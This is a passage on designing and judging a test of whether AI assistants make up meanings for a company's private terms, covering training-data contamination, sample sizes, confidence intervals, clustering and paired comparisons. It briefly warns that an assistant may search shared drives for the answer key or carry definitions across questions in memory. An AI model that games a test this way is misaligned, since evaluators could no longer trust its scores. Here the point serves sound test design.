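A model that has seen a test in training may do better on it without having improved in general. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since their questions are public and the training data for one family of models they tested included part of one question set. A company should keep its list of terms private and check whether its contract lets the AI provider train on what employees type.

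A more immediate risk is that the assistant will use its own tools to find the answers. If the tester saves the answer key on the company's shared drive, the assistant may find it when it searches for "PSR". An assistant with a memory may also save the definition during one question and use it in the next, even though the files for that question are supposed to lack it. The tester should therefore store the key where the assistant can't search and clear the assistant's memory after each question.

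After a tester deletes a definition from the files, the expansion may still appear in a file name, a calendar entry or a slide image, so the tester should search for "Pipeline Status Report" as well as "PSR". Otherwise, a correct answer that the assistant found in a remaining copy could look like an invention.

### How certain a result from 100 questions is

Suppose an assistant invents a meaning in 10 of 100 replies. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one sample to another, is

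√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. The Wilson interval, a slightly better method for small samples, gives these ranges:

| Errors in 100 replies | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 20 | 13.3% to 28.9% |

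If one assistant makes 10 errors in 100 replies and another makes 15, a company can't tell which is better, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points. The company would need about 385 replies to measure a 10% error rate to within 3 percentage points.

These calculations assume that every reply is independent, but replies about the same term tend to succeed or fail together. In Dasu and colleagues' test, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model only 15%. In the proposed test, each version of the files yields 120 replies about only 40 private terms. If replies about the same term had a correlation of 0.3, the 120 would provide about as much information as 75 independent ones. Adding terms therefore helps more than adding wordings.

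The company can allow for this by drawing terms at random thousands of times, keeping each term's replies together, and recalculating the error rate each time to see how much it varies. Wilcox and colleagues did the same with their questions and found that the 10.8-point rise in Fable's abstentions could plausibly be between 5.7 and 16.1 points.

Comparing two assistants on the same questions gives a clearer result than comparing their separate error rates. Suppose a company asks 100 questions, each about a different term, before and after adding a glossary. The glossary fixes 12 replies and spoils 2. If the glossary made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that it helped.
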